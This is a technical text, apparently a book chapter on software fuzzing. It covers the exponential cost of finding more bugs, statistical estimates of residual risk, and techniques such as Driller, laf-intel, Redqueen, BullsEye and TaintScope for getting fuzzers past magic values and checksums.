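Böhme and Falk (2020), in *Fuzzing: On the Exponential Cost of Vulnerability Discovery*, investigated how much adding machines helps to find the remaining bugs. They ran libFuzzer for six hours at a time, four times on each of 263 programs from OSS-Fuzz and 20 times on each of 25 programs with known vulnerabilities. They also ran AFL on six large programs for at least four days at a time. The experiments used more than four years of processor time in total.

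Böhme and Falk simulated the larger numbers of machines by dividing the times in the logs of their runs, so that a crash after 60 minutes on one machine counts as a crash after 30 minutes on two. This assumes that the machines share every new seed at once and lose no time doing so, which makes the results optimistic.

Under these assumptions, twice as many machines find the same bugs in half the time. One machine takes 5 hours and 40 minutes to find the known vulnerabilities, and 512 machines take less than a minute. The speedup comes from dividing the single-machine time by the number of machines, so the logs are not independent evidence for it.

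Finding more bugs in the same time requires many more machines. Each doubling of the machines added roughly the same number of finds, so going from 16 machines to 32 helped only about as much as going from one to two. A straight line relating additional finds to the number of doublings accounts for 97.3 percent of the variation in known vulnerabilities found in eight minutes, 98.8 percent for crashes in the OSS-Fuzz programs, and 99.6 percent for edges.

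The six programs that Böhme and Falk fuzzed with AFL fit the law less well. In three of them, the number of seeds added followed the predicted line, and the other three did worse than predicted. On the network analyzer Wireshark, 64 machines covered no more in 45 minutes than eight did. On the XML library libxml2, coverage suddenly began to grow faster partway through and then followed a second straight line. Unlike OSS-Fuzz in its daily work, Böhme and Falk also removed the seeds that came with the OSS-Fuzz programs, because with them the fuzzers soon stopped making progress. The law therefore describes young campaigns best, and applying it to programs that Google has fuzzed for years is an extrapolation.

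The reason for the pattern is easiest to see for a blind fuzzer. Let pᵢ be the chance that a random input triggers bug number i. The chance that one input misses the bug is 1 − pᵢ, and the chance that n inputs all miss it is (1 − pᵢ)ⁿ. The expected number of bugs found after n inputs is the sum, over all bugs, of the chance that at least one input hits:

```text
S(n) = Σ [1 − (1 − pᵢ)ⁿ]
```

Now suppose that one bug has a probability of 1 in 1,000, the next 1 in 10,000, the next 1 in 100,000, and so on without end. The table shows the chance of having found each of the first four bugs, and the expected total number found, including all the rarer ones.

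| Inputs | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in a million | Expected total |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1,000 | 63% | 10% | 1% | 0.1% | 0.74 |
| 10,000 | >99.9% | 63% | 10% | 1% | 1.74 |
| 100,000 | >99.9% | >99.9% | 63% | 10% | 2.74 |
| 1,000,000 | >99.9% | >99.9% | >99.9% | 63% | 3.74 |

Each row is the previous row shifted one place to the right, with a bug that is almost certain to be found added on the left. Running ten times as many inputs therefore finds one more bug. At 10,000 inputs a second, the first bug takes about a tenth of a second to find on average. The seventh takes 28 hours, the eighth 12 days, the ninth 4 months, the tenth 3 years and the eleventh 32 years.

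The result depends on the bugs' probabilities of being found being spread over many orders of magnitude. If each input had a one-in-a-million chance of triggering any given bug, the fuzzer would find almost nothing in the first 10,000 inputs and nearly everything within the first 10 million. If only one bug is left, doubling the machines nearly doubles the chance of finding it, until that chance is no longer small. Böhme and Falk simulated programs with 1, 10, 100 and 1,000 bugs, drawing the probabilities from a wide range. With one bug, the number of finds followed this steep curve, and with 1,000, the curves for the individual bugs added up to a straight line. They present the simulation as an explanation of their measurements, not a proof.

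For a coverage-guided fuzzer, the probabilities also change during the run. When AFL started from the word "hello", the chance its next input would be a valid JPEG was practically zero, and it rose with each useful seed AFL saved. Sharing seeds matters for the same reason. In a preliminary test, 32 coverage-guided fuzzers that kept separate corpora hardly did better than 32 blind ones. The fuzzing researcher Cornelius Aschermann replied to Böhme and Falk that a bug's difficulty is not fixed, since better mutations or feedback can make it orders of magnitude easier to find. In the example above, making every bug 1,000 times as likely to be found adds three bugs at once, as many as 1,000 times the machines would.

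Another way to reduce fuzzing effort is to choose when to fuzz. *Raise or Check?* (2026) used data from 15 C and C++ projects in OSS-Fuzz to predict the days on which developers were likely to have introduced a vulnerability. It then simulated five ways of scheduling extra fuzzing on those days. Even the most efficient one needed about 92 additional sessions per vulnerability.

### An attacker with more machines

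Böhme and Falk apply their law to a contest between Google and an attacker who uses the same fuzzer. In their example, Google has stopped finding bugs on 25,000 machines, so it rents 100 times as many for a month, finds five critical bugs and fixes them. An attacker who then runs 250 million machines, 100 times Google's enlarged fleet, should find at most about five more in a month. For an attacker with only twice the enlarged fleet, they estimate the chance of finding an unknown critical bug at about 15 percent or less. That figure seems to be the chance of finding one particular bug, since a factor of 100 is 6.6 doublings, and five bugs spread over those doublings is about 0.75 bugs per doubling.

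If the defender has run n inputs and the attacker runs k times as many, the two together have run (k + 1)n. The attacker can then expect to find S((k + 1)n) − S(n) bugs that the defender missed. In the example with one bug per factor of ten, this is the base-10 logarithm of k + 1. An attacker with 100 times the defender's resources can expect about 2 bugs, and one with twice the resources about 0.5. An attacker with the same resources as the defender can still expect 0.3, because two random searches do not find exactly the same rare bugs.

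An attacker therefore gains little by using more machines than the defender, which favors a defender who fuzzes early and fixes every bug found. But an attacker may need only one bug. If the defender has left known bugs unfixed, or has never fuzzed a program at all, the other half of the law applies, and many machines find in minutes what would take one machine many hours. An attacker can also use a different method, since a new harness, a sanitizer for a different kind of error or a person reading the code can make a one-in-a-trillion bug easy to find.

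### Estimating what a quiet campaign has missed

Most fuzzing sessions find nothing, so it would be useful to know how much that means. Böhme (2018), in *STADS*, borrowed a method from ecology. An ecologist who catches insects in a rain forest wants to know how likely the next insect is to belong to a species that is not yet in the collection. In fuzzing, each input is an insect, and its species is the path it takes through the program together with whether it crashes. (A path here means what AFL counts as one, a set of edges with roughly the same hit counts.)

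The standard estimate is named after Alan Turing and his colleague I. J. Good, and The Fuzzing Book's *When To Stop Fuzzing* introduces it through Turing's work on the German Enigma cipher machine. It needs only the number of species that have occurred exactly once, known as singletons:

```text
chance that the next input is new ≈ singletons / inputs so far
```

This is because each of the n inputs was equally likely to come last, and the last input is a new discovery only if its species is a singleton, meaning that no other input belongs to it. The share of such inputs is the number of singletons divided by n. The formula for bugs leads to the same answer. A species with probability pᵢ is a singleton after n inputs with probability n·pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)ⁿ⁻¹, so the expected number of singletons divided by n is the sum of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)ⁿ⁻¹. The true chance that the next input discovers something is the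 sum of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)ⁿ, which is almost identical when the species are rare.

Böhme tried this on djpeg, the JPEG decoder from Zalewski's run, using the version in libjpeg-turbo. He fuzzed it with AFL and AddressSanitizer for a week. After 12 hours and 63.6 million inputs, the run had 447 singletons, so the estimated chance of a new path was 7 in a million per input, or one new path every minute and a half. After 24 hours and 124.8 million inputs, it had 95 singletons, and the estimate had dropped to 0.8 in a million, or one every 15 minutes. AFL's display shows only the time since the last new path, which was 18 minutes at the first reading and 31 seconds at the second. That would suggest the search was speeding up.

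AFL found no crash all week. A crash would have been a new species, so the next input should be no more likely to crash than to belong to any new species. Böhme argues that testing can therefore show the absence of bugs with a certain likelihood, contrary to the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra's remark that it can show only their presence.

This assurance is limited. A risk of 0.8 in a million applies to a single input, and AFL ran more than 60 million inputs every 12 hours. Böhme notes that the estimate covers only inputs the fuzzer can produce by mutating its seeds. It also covers only errors that the oracle detects. Without AddressSanitizer, a 17-byte note that silently overwrites one byte in `read_note` belongs to the same species as a harmless note. Most importantly, the estimate assumes random sampling, but attackers choose their inputs. A fuzzer may have a one-in-billions chance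 of reaching a bug behind a four-byte constant that the program checks all at once, while someone who has read the code can reach it on the first try.

### How the estimate goes wrong

Good and Turing's method assumes that every input comes from the same distribution. A coverage-guided fuzzer violates this assumption by design. In the toy program that crashes on "HI!", inputs that begin with "HI" become far more likely once the fuzzer has saved one that starts with H. Nothing in the earlier inputs indicated that this would happen.

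The estimate based on singletons can also lag behind the current rate of discovery. Suppose a fuzzer has run 100 million inputs and has no singletons left. It then gets past a difficult check, and the next million inputs bring 50 new paths, each seen once. The estimate is 50 divided by 101 million, or about 0.5 in a million, but the fuzzer is finding new paths at about 100 times that rate.

Böhme's own data contain errors of this sort. After ten minutes on libjpeg-turbo, AFL had covered 70.5 percent of the statements, and a related formula predicted 71.7 percent at 15 minutes, but the actual figure was 83.3 percent. Another formula uses singletons and species seen twice to estimate how many paths AFL could ever find. Its estimate was about 6,400 after 12 hours and about 5,200 after 24, but by the end of the week AFL had already found 5,392. A tester who stopped after a day would therefore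 have thought the search more complete than it was. Most of Böhme's other coverage predictions were within one percentage point, and the estimates generally improved as campaigns went on.

According to Shirai and colleagues, Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz later showed in *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing* (2021) that the existing methods significantly underestimate the risk of undiscovered bugs in coverage-guided campaigns.

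Counting edges instead of whole paths can cause an error in the opposite direction. In *Dependency-aware Residual Risk Analysis*, Lee and Böhme (2025) give the example of a program with a long, rarely visited branch. After 99 runs there are 4 singletons, and the estimate is 0.04. The hundredth run enters the long branch and covers more than 1,000 new edges. This raises the number of singletons to 1,021 and the estimate to 10.21, although a probability cannot exceed 1. Because all those edges came from a single input, Lee and Böhme instead count the inputs that contain at least one singleton. There are 3, so the estimate becomes 0.03. On eight programs from FuzzBench, their method's typical error was one-fifth that of the older estimate. A tester who used the older estimate to decide when to stop would have wasted seven times as much time as one who used the new estimate. The proof behind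 the new method still assumes a fixed distribution, although in tests with coverage-guided fuzzing the method's error was up to ten times smaller than the older estimate's.

Comparing a fuzzer with a different kind of search is a more direct test of what it misses. Between April and September 2026, Google ran two automatic systems, Fuzzilli and BigSleep, on new changes to V8. Fuzzilli is a fuzzer for JavaScript engines, while BigSleep has a language model review the code and write test cases. Groß counted 37 vulnerabilities from Fuzzilli and 45 from BigSleep, with an overlap of 25 percent. This way of counting tends to miss overlap, so Groß also tested whether each system could in principle find what the other had reported since 2023, and estimated the overlap at about 60 percent. Even by the higher figure, many of the vulnerabilities could be found by only one of the two systems, although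 Google had fuzzed V8 intensively for years.

When a fuzzer finds nothing for a long time, the setup may also be at fault. When comparing languages, Shirai and colleagues excluded every project with fewer than ten bugs, more than half of the 1,311 in OSS-Fuzz. They thought it improbable that so much fuzzing would find almost nothing in a project unless the fuzzer was misconfigured or the harness reached too little of the code.

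## Magic values: the Cyber Grand Challenge and the use of symbolic execution

A single check can also stall a fuzzer. When a program compares input with a four-byte magic value all at once, AFL has to guess all four bytes blindly, and a few such checks in a row can delay it for weeks.

The Cyber Grand Challenge gave researchers a large set of programs on which to try remedies. DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, ran this contest for systems that find and repair vulnerabilities without human help, and held the final in August 2016. In the qualifying round, each system had 24 hours to find memory errors in 131 programs written for the contest, and had to prove each error with an input that crashed the program. According to *REDQUEEN* (Aschermann, Schumilo and colleagues, 2019), all the teams used fuzzing.

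*Driller* (Stephens, Grosen and colleagues, 2016) describes a tool that fuzzes a program until coverage stalls, then uses symbolic execution to get past the blocking check. Researchers call this combination hybrid fuzzing.

### How Driller divides the work

Driller combines AFL, whose search logic is unchanged, with a symbolic execution engine called angr. Stephens and colleagues distinguish between general input, for which many values will do (such as a user's name), and specific input, for which only a few will (such as the name of a command). Checks on specific input divide a program into compartments. AFL explores each compartment, and angr finds the values that lead to the next one.

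Driller runs AFL first and treats it as stuck once it has made a number of mutations proportional to the input's length without reaching a new edge. Driller then gives angr the seeds that were the first to take some edge or to move a loop's count into a new bucket.

For each seed, angr runs the program with the input bytes as unknowns, but adds the condition that each unknown equals the corresponding byte of the seed. This leaves only one possible route, so the number of paths cannot explode. At each branch, Driller checks whether the side not taken would be a new edge. If so, it temporarily drops the conditions that fix the bytes, keeps those collected along the route, and uses the solver to find an input that takes the other side. Then it continues along the seed's route to the next branch. AFL adds the solved inputs to its queue and continues fuzzing.

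### One check in a contest program

One of the contest programs receives a design for an electrical circuit and models its connections. Before reading the design, it runs a check that looks roughly like this:

```c
switch (mode) {
    case 13980:  build();   break;
    case 809110: examine(); break;
    default:     result = INVALID_MODE;
}
```

AFL got stuck here after reaching only 58 basic blocks. The mode is a 32-bit number taken from the input, and only two values work, so a random value has about one chance in 2.1 billion of being right. Any other value leads to the default branch.

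When angr followed AFL's seeds to the switch, the condition for the first case was that four input bytes, read as a number, equal 13,980. The solver got the bytes directly from this condition, as 9c 36 00 00 in base 16. It found the bytes for 809,110 in the same way, and AFL continued from both inputs.

AFL soon got stuck at another check, and a second call to angr helped it past. AFL then reached 271 more blocks by itself, in the code that parses the circuit design. A third call reached 74 blocks that add particular components, such as a circuit breaker whose model number must be 15 or 20. AFL altered the resulting inputs until one crashed the program, about two and a quarter hours into the run. Neither AFL nor symbolic execution crashed it when used alone.

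### Results on 126 programs

Stephens and colleagues excluded five programs made up of several communicating parts and ran each method on the other 126 for up to 24 hours per program. Symbolic execution alone crashed 16 programs, AFL alone crashed 68, and Driller crashed 77. The top-scoring team in the qualifying round also crashed 77, but it had to build its system before seeing the programs, while Driller's developers had extra time to refine theirs.

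Driller crashed only nine of the 58 programs that AFL alone could not crash. AFL had stopped making progress on 41 of the 58. Angr produced new inputs for 13 of those 41, and AFL then crashed the nine. Symbolic execution alone had already crashed three of them. In the remaining 17 programs, AFL kept finding new edges or loop counts for all 24 hours without causing a crash, so blocking checks were not the main obstacle there.

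In the 13 programs where angr did help, it supplied only 101 inputs in total, but they made a large difference. On average, AFL had found 28 percent of the edges before the first call to angr, angr's inputs added 15 percent, and AFL found the remaining 57 percent by fuzzing from those inputs.

Zalewski replied to Eißfeldt's *'Driller' tool uses AFL* (2016), a post on AFL's mailing list. He considered Driller's approach viable and the contest programs probably a legitimate benchmark, but added that finding new bugs in real, well-fuzzed software would be stronger evidence.

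### Why symbolic execution does not replace fuzzing

Symbolic execution supplied the values that AFL could not guess, yet alone it crashed fewer than a quarter as many programs as AFL. The main reason is the number of paths. Stephens and colleagues illustrate this with a program much like the following one, which reads 100 characters and a number:

```c
int count = 0;
for (int i = 0; i < 100; i++)
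    if (x[i] == 'B')
        count++;
if (count == 25)
    if (magic == 0x42d614f8)
        vulnerable();
```

The 100 tests in the loop give a symbolic execution engine 2¹⁰⁰ paths to explore, about 10³⁰. The engine in the experiment merged similar paths, but this only delays the explosion in their number.

AFL's hit counts get it past the first check. It keeps inputs with more and more Bs until the count is in the bucket for 16 to 31, and random changes can then produce an input with exactly 25. AFL then gets stuck at the magic value. Driller passes the input with 25 Bs to angr, which follows only that input's path through the loop and uses the solver to find the magic value.

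Symbolic execution is also slow. The engine interprets each instruction instead of running it directly on the processor, and the solver may take a long time on a complicated path condition. Driller stops any trace that runs for more than an hour or uses more than 4 GB of memory.

The engine also needs a model of everything outside the program and, as Aschermann and colleagues point out, the exact meaning of every processor instruction. This makes symbolic execution hard to use on programs that contain unusual instructions or run on uncommon operating systems. Random numbers also cause trouble, because some contest programs send one to the user and expect it back. Driller fixes the random numbers during fuzzing so that the same reply always works, and after a crash it uses angr to work out which input bytes must repeat the program's output.

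Driller has another weakness because it uses AFL's record of edges to decide what to solve. Suppose a program compares a command with "first cmd", "second cmd" and "crash cmd", using the same character-by-character function each time. All three comparisons share the edges inside that function. Once a run has taken those edges, Driller no longer calls the solver for them, so it may never construct "crash cmd". To reduce the problem, Driller explores a short distance beyond each new edge, but its developers consider this an imperfect solution.

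### When random testing is faster

An input from a solver takes far longer to generate than a mutated one. Böhme and Paul (2015), in *A Probabilistic Analysis of the Efficiency of Automated Software Testing*, calculate how much longer a systematic method can take per input before random testing becomes more efficient. They divide all possible inputs into k partitions. The inputs in a partition either all reveal the same error or all reveal none, so one test is enough to check the whole partition. Their systematic method never tests the same partition twice, which is better than any real method can do. Random testing often retests partitions but does no analysis. A random input takes one unit of time, and a systematic one takes c units.

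Suppose a tester wants to reach partitions that together hold a share x of all inputs. The systematic method needs xk inputs on average, which take xkc units of time. For random testing, let pᵢ be the share of inputs in partition i. After n random inputs, the expected share in partitions not yet reached is the sum on the left:

```text
Σ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)ⁿ  ≤  Σ pᵢe^(−npᵢ)  ≤  k/(en)
```

The same sum gave the chance of a new discovery in Good and Turing's method. The last step holds because y·e^(−y) is never greater than 1/e, so each of the k terms is at most 1/(en). To bring the unreached share down to 1 − x, random testing therefore needs at most k/(e(1 − x)) inputs. This is less than the systematic method's xkc units whenever c is greater than

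```text
1 / (ex(1 − x))
```

For x = 90 percent, the limit is about 4.1. If a random test takes 10 milliseconds, a systematic test must take less than 41 milliseconds, or random testing will reach 90 percent sooner on average. The limit is lower if all partitions are the same size.

| Share of inputs to reach | Highest c at which the systematic method can win, any program | Highest c if all partitions are the same size |
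|---:|---:|---:|
| 80% | 2.3 | 2.0 |
| 90% | 4.1 | 2.6 |
| 99% | 37 | 4.7 |

In *On the Efficiency of Automated Testing*, an earlier version of this work, Böhme and Paul point out that because analysis usually takes longer as a program grows, there is a program size beyond which random testing is generally more efficient than such methods.

Symbolic execution far exceeds these limits. An engine that takes one second per input takes 10,000 times as long as a fuzzer that makes 10,000 runs a second. But the comparison is different for a magic value, because the inputs that contain it are a tiny share of the total and hardly count toward 90 or even 99 percent. Suppose a program has 1,000 partitions and its only bug is behind a 32-bit constant. Random testing needs about 4.3 billion inputs on average to find the bug, while the systematic method needs at most 1,000. The systematic method would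 find the bug sooner on average even if each of its inputs took four million times as long. Böhme and Paul derive a separate limit for the number of errors found in a given time, which also rises as the smallest partition with an error shrinks.

They also propose a hybrid that starts with random testing and switches when the expected wait for the next discovery exceeds c. With 100 partitions of equal size and a c of 10, it switches after 90 discoveries. In 24,000 simulations, the hybrid did about as well as the better of the two methods, or better than both. Driller similarly calls the solver when AFL gets stuck, but it also switches back, since each solved check can open up code that AFL can explore quickly.

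### Splitting comparisons into single bytes

A solver is more than a simple magic value requires, because the constant is already written in the program. In August 2016, a programmer nicknamed laf-intel announced a cheaper remedy in *Circumventing Fuzzing Roadblocks with Compiler Transformations* (2016), a post on AFL's mailing list. It is a set of compiler passes that rewrite comparisons so that AFL can work out the constants itself. They turn Zalewski's check for 0x12345678 into something like this:

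```c
if ((v >> 24) == 0x12)
    if (((v >> 16) & 0xff) == 0x34)
        if (((v >> 8) & 0xff) == 0x56)
            if ((v & 0xff) == 0x78)
                goto terminate_now;
```

The program behaves as before, but each byte now has its own branch. Laf-intel deliberately adds steps like those AFL got by accident in the CDATA case. Zalewski replied to the announcement within five minutes, called it "very cool" and asked whether to build it into AFL.

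*AFL++*, by Fioraldi, Maier and colleagues, describes how the passes handle other comparisons. The passes replace "greater than or equal" with separate tests for "greater" and "equal", and split a comparison of signed numbers into a test of the signs and an unsigned comparison. They then break 16-, 32- or 64-bit unsigned comparisons into 8-bit ones. They also expand calls to functions such as `strcmp` if one of the strings is known at compile time.

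The method requires the target's source code, which rules out most commercial software. Steelix splits comparisons in compiled programs, but according to Aschermann and colleagues, its developers reported that laf-intel made more than seven times as many runs per second. AFL++ includes the laf-intel passes, but users must turn them on before compiling, as its *README.laf-intel.md* explains.

### Copying the compared value into the input

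Redqueen, the fuzzer that Aschermann and colleagues built at Ruhr University Bochum, needs neither source code nor a solver. Programs often compare parts of their input almost unchanged, so if a program compares some input bytes with a constant, Redqueen can find those bytes in the input and overwrite them with the constant.

In the developers' example, the target continues only if the first eight bytes of the input are `MAGICHDR`, and the seed is `TestSeedInput`. The program reads the eight bytes as one 64-bit number and compares it all at once. Redqueen proceeds as follows:

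1. It runs the seed once with a breakpoint on every comparison and records the two values compared. The processor stores the lowest byte of a number first, so the values written out as text are backward: `deeStseT` and `RDHCIGAM`.
2. It cannot tell from the comparison whether the program requires the values to be equal or one to be smaller, so it also tries the second value plus one and minus one.
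3. It reverses the bytes, which gives the rule "replace `TestSeed` with `MAGICHDR`" and two variants with `LAGICHDR` and `NAGICHDR`.
4. It searches the seed for `TestSeed`, makes the replacement and runs the target on `MAGICHDRInput`, which passes the check.

The variants have a useful side effect, since values that are too large or too small by one often trigger bugs.

Redqueen can have trouble finding the right place in the input if the compared value occurs many times. For example, the smallest valid disk image in ext4, a common Linux format, is 64 KB and consists mostly of zeros. If the program compares one of these zeros with a constant, Redqueen has more than 60,000 places to try. It therefore makes a second copy of the seed and replaces as many bytes as it can with random ones without changing the recorded coverage. The developers call this colorization.

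Suppose the seed for the `MAGICHDR` target is a row of 32 Zs. The comparison shows eight Zs, which match at about two dozen positions. Redqueen replaces the whole row with random letters, starting with `QYISLKFY`. The check still fails and the program takes the same route, so Redqueen can keep the change. The comparison now shows `QYISLKFY`, which occurs only at the beginning of the input, so Redqueen has to try `MAGICHDR` in only that position.

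Replacing every byte of a real file usually changes the program's route. Redqueen then restores the original bytes, divides the range in half and tries each half separately, always taking the largest remaining range next. This typically takes a few hundred runs, with a limit of 1,000. Redqueen does this only once for each new seed, so the millions of ordinary fuzzing runs stay fast.

Aschermann and colleagues tested Redqueen on LAVA-M, a set of four programs with planted bugs. It found all but two of the 2,265 listed bugs, plus 335 unlisted ones. This test suits Redqueen unusually well because each planted bug requires a particular multi-byte value in the input. On the GNU binutils, a collection of tools for handling compiled programs, Redqueen covered more code than the competing fuzzers in every case. It reached the same coverage 2 to 200 times as fast as laf-intel and AFLFast, an improved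 version of AFL, and 5 to 5,000 times as fast as the symbolic execution engine KLEE and the fuzzer VUzzer.

Redqueen also found 65 new bugs, 10 of them in two Linux file system drivers and the rest in 16 other programs and libraries. This is closer to the evidence Zalewski had wanted from Driller. The paper reports 16 entries in CVE, the public catalog of vulnerabilities, and Aschermann's conference slides list 24, including flaws in the command shell bash and the image tool ImageMagick.

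AFL++ includes its own version of Redqueen's method, called CmpLog. It replaces Redqueen's breakpoints with a table in shared memory, where the target records the values from the last 256 times it made each comparison. Fioraldi and colleagues found that colorization could slow a target down badly if it put a random number into a size field, so AFL++ discards a random change if it makes the target more than twice as slow. In their tests of AFL++'s features, every technique helped on some targets and hurt on others.

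### Inputs that change before the comparison

Redqueen's method fails if the program transforms the input too much before comparing it. The conference slides by Stephens and colleagues contain a check of this kind, which in C would be:

```c
if (x > 10 && x * x == 152399025)
    win();
```

Suppose a program squares the number in its input and compares the result with 152,399,025. If the input is the text "20", the comparison shows 400 and 152,399,025. Redqueen searches the input for 400 and does not find it, so it has nothing to replace. A solver can work backward to 12,345, the square root of 152,399,025. A fuzzer might guess a five-digit number, but not a much longer one. The same problem occurs when a program decompresses or decrypts its input before the check, because the compared bytes no longer occur in the file.

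Redqueen can undo a few simple transformations. It tries both byte orders, numbers padded to a larger size, strings that end at a zero byte, and numbers written as decimal digits. Decimal digits are awkward for symbolic execution because converting text to a number involves a loop over unknown characters, while Redqueen only has to convert one known number into digits. Its developers judged from the coverage that this list handles most common cases, and users can add other encodings.

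AFL++ limits the time lost on comparisons that look solvable but are not. Each time it fails to produce a useful input from a comparison, it becomes less likely to try that comparison again.

It is hard to say how often such transformations stop fuzzers in practice. Sarafov, Markvica and Brunthaler point out that benchmarks measure coverage or count bugs, and that researchers have done little to study which programming constructs block a fuzzer. Their tool TEPHRA generates bug-free programs with different obstacles built in.

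### Magic values in firmware in 2026

Magic values remain a problem in firmware, the software inside devices such as routers and cameras. *BullsEye* (Ralli and Coppa, 2026) describes a fuzzer for checking whether a device is exposed to a known vulnerability in a component that its manufacturer reused. Manufacturers rarely publish the source code that laf-intel's passes need. CmpLog can work without source code, but AFL++'s version for compiled programs supported only x86 and ARM processors. Many devices use MIPS processors instead, so Ralli and Coppa had to adapt CmpLog to them seven years after Redqueen.

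BullsEye is a directed fuzzer, meaning the user tells it where in the program the suspected flaw is. Earlier directed fuzzers spend more time on seeds whose route comes close to that place, measured in jumps between blocks. This can favor the wrong seed. In one example, seed A is one jump away but must match a 32-byte secret token and has no byte right. Seed B is three jumps away, at a check that requires a length of at most 255. Its length is 258, and flipping one bit would make it 2. The earlier fuzzers spend more time on seed A, although seed B is far more likely to make progress.

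The usual rule for keeping inputs has a similar fault, since AFL discards an input that gets only half of a constant right. BullsEye records the values in each important comparison and calculates how close they are. It keeps an input that comes closer to passing a difficult check, even if it reaches no new code, and protects the bytes that already match from further mutation. This lets it detect partial progress without splitting the comparison.

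Ralli and Coppa tested BullsEye on 40 known vulnerability sites in 32 firmware images. It triggered all 40, while the best of four other fuzzers on the same emulator triggered 35. On average, it was 9.5 to 72.5 times as fast as the others. The comparison does not show how much of this advantage came from keeping half-right inputs, because BullsEye also measures distance, divides its time and detects memory errors in new ways.

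It also uses a language model to help write descriptions of the input format. A fuzzer that changes bytes at random tends to break a web request before the device has read past the first line. A grammar prevents this by listing the parts of a valid request and the order in which they come. A small one might look like this:

```text
request → method " " path " HTTP/1.1" newline headers newline
method  → "GET" | "POST"
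headers → "" | name ": " value newline headers
```

A plugin called the Grammar Mutator builds complete requests from such rules. It stores each request as a tree, so it can swap one header for another without damaging the rest. The fuzzer still uses coverage to decide which requests to keep. Fixed strings such as "HTTP/1.1" are correct every time, so the fuzzer does not have to discover them.

A model can do much of the work of writing a grammar, but the fuzzer then depends on what the model included. If the grammar omits an undocumented command, the Grammar Mutator will never generate it. A generator can also miss bugs by producing only valid input. If it always gave a note its true length, it would never produce the short file with a large length field that makes `read_note` read past the end of its input.

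## Checksums, signatures and other checks that hide progress

A magic value stays the same from one file to the next, so a fuzzer needs to find it only once. After that, a saved seed contains the value, and most altered copies of the seed still do. A checksum is harder to match because a program computes it from some data and stores it with that data, so the correct number changes whenever the data does.

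A PNG image, for example, consists of chunks, each with a length, a four-letter type, some data and a four-byte checksum. The encoder computes the checksum from the type and the data with a method called CRC-32. The first chunk gives the size and color format of the image. For an image one pixel high in ordinary 8-bit color, its checksum depends on the width as follows:

| Width in the file | Checksum the decoder requires |
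|---:|---|
| 1 | `90 77 53 de` |
| 2 | `7b 40 e8 dd` |
| 3 | `94 82 83 e3` |

Changing the width from 1 to 2 flips two bits of the data and changes 19 of the 32 bits of the correct checksum. A fuzzer that makes this change leaves the old checksum in place. The decoder recomputes the checksum, finds a mismatch, and can reject the file before running any code that uses the width. *TaintScope* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2010) reports that Adobe Acrobat refused to decompress the image data in altered PNG files and exited at once.

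Guessing the four checksum bytes takes as long as guessing a four-byte magic value, about five days at 10,000 runs a second, but the guess is right for only one version of the data. Trying a thousand different changes to the chunk would take more than 13 years. Splitting the comparison into single bytes reduces the work to about a thousand tries, which the fuzzer has to repeat after each change. Redqueen does better because the decoder computes the right checksum just before the comparison, and Redqueen can copy it into the file. But it also has to start again whenever the data changes.

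PNG also has a second layer of checksums, because it compresses pixels in the zlib format, which includes a checksum of the uncompressed data. A fuzzer that changes a pixel must correct this inner checksum first, and then the chunk's checksum, which covers the inner one.

### Taking the check out

The simplest remedy is to compile the target without the check. The libFuzzer manual suggests a standard name for the switch that does this:

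```c
#ifndef FUZZING_BUILD_MODE_UNSAFE_FOR_PRODUCTION
    if (crc32(chunk) != stored_checksum)
        return reject("bad checksum");
#endif
```

Developers can make the fuzzing build accept any checksum and keep the check in the version users get. Or the harness can write the correct checksum into each input before passing it to the unmodified target. Either way, someone has to know that the check exists and how it works.

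TaintScope, built at Peking University and Texas A&M University, finds and bypasses such checks automatically. It works on compiled programs and needs no description of the file format. It runs the program on a valid file, labels each input byte with its position, and follows the labels through the program's calculations to determine which bytes influence each branch. Most branches depend on only a few bytes, but a branch that compares checksums depends on all the data the checksum covers. TaintScope therefore treats any branch that depends on more than 16 bytes as a possible checksum check.

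In a program that decompresses images, many branches unrelated to checksums also meet this condition, because one decompressed byte can depend on the whole compressed stream. To narrow down the candidates, TaintScope runs the program on several valid files and just over ten damaged ones, and looks for a branch that always goes one way for the valid files and the other way for the damaged ones. In Acrobat, this reduced 5,805 candidates to one. TaintScope also located the checksum tests in the seven other programs that Wang and colleagues tried.

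During fuzzing, TaintScope forces this branch to go the way it does for valid files. It also uses the labels to choose which bytes to change. In image files of roughly 1,000 to 7,000 bytes, fewer than 50 bytes influenced how much memory the program requested. TaintScope sets such bytes to very small, very large or negative values and leaves the rest of the file unchanged.

### Repairing the file that crashes

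A file that crashes the altered program usually has the wrong checksum, so the original program would reject it. TaintScope repairs the checksum with symbolic execution, but only in files that cause a crash, because each repair takes minutes. Repairing a PNG file with four checksums took 272 seconds.

If the solver treated the whole file as unknown, it would have to work backward through the entire checksum calculation, which Wang and colleagues considered beyond the solvers of the time for complex algorithms such as MD5. TaintScope avoids this by leaving the data fixed and treating only the stored checksum as unknown:

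```text
Checksum(data) = T(stored bytes)    becomes    c = T(stored bytes)
```

Here c is the number the program computes from the data during the run, and T is any conversion it applies to the stored bytes. A tar archive, for instance, stores its checksum as octal digits, so the solver has to find the digits that represent c. TaintScope then runs the unaltered program on the repaired file to see whether it still crashes.

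Wang and colleagues used TaintScope to find 27 previously unknown vulnerabilities in programs that included Acrobat, Microsoft Paint, Google's photo viewer Picasa and the image tool ImageMagick. They list 12 that required bypassing a checksum, none of them in those four programs. The other 15 show the value of changing the right bytes rather than getting past checksums. The researchers did not run an ordinary fuzzer on the same programs, so their results do not show how many of the 12 it would have missed.

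One of the 12 was in wxWidgets, a toolkit for building graphical programs. When loading a PNG image, wxWidgets reserved memory one row at a time, and the amount depended on the image's width. If it could not get enough memory for a row, it released the earlier rows and jumped to an error handler that released them again. Releasing memory twice can let an attacker run code. An ordinary fuzzer could easily have put a huge number in the width field, but the checksum test would have rejected the file.

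*T-Fuzz* (Peng, Shoshitaishvili and Payer, 2018) extended the idea of changing the program, applying it to other checks that random inputs fail, such as those on magic values and hashes. After a crash, it also uses symbolic execution to calculate an input that crashes the original program.

### Crashes that no real input can cause

Bypassing a plain checksum is fairly safe, because a correct checksum exists for any data. Other checks protect the code that follows them. Suppose the programmer of `read_note` had added this line to stop the function from reading past the end of its input:

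```c
if (len > size - 2)
    return -1;
```

This branch also separates valid notes from damaged ones. A tool that removed it would soon report a read past the end of the input, an error that cannot occur in the repaired `read_note`. Any tool that bypasses checks therefore has to confirm the crashes it finds on the original program. If the solver fails to find a suitable input, the crash may be a false alarm, or the equations may be too hard to solve.

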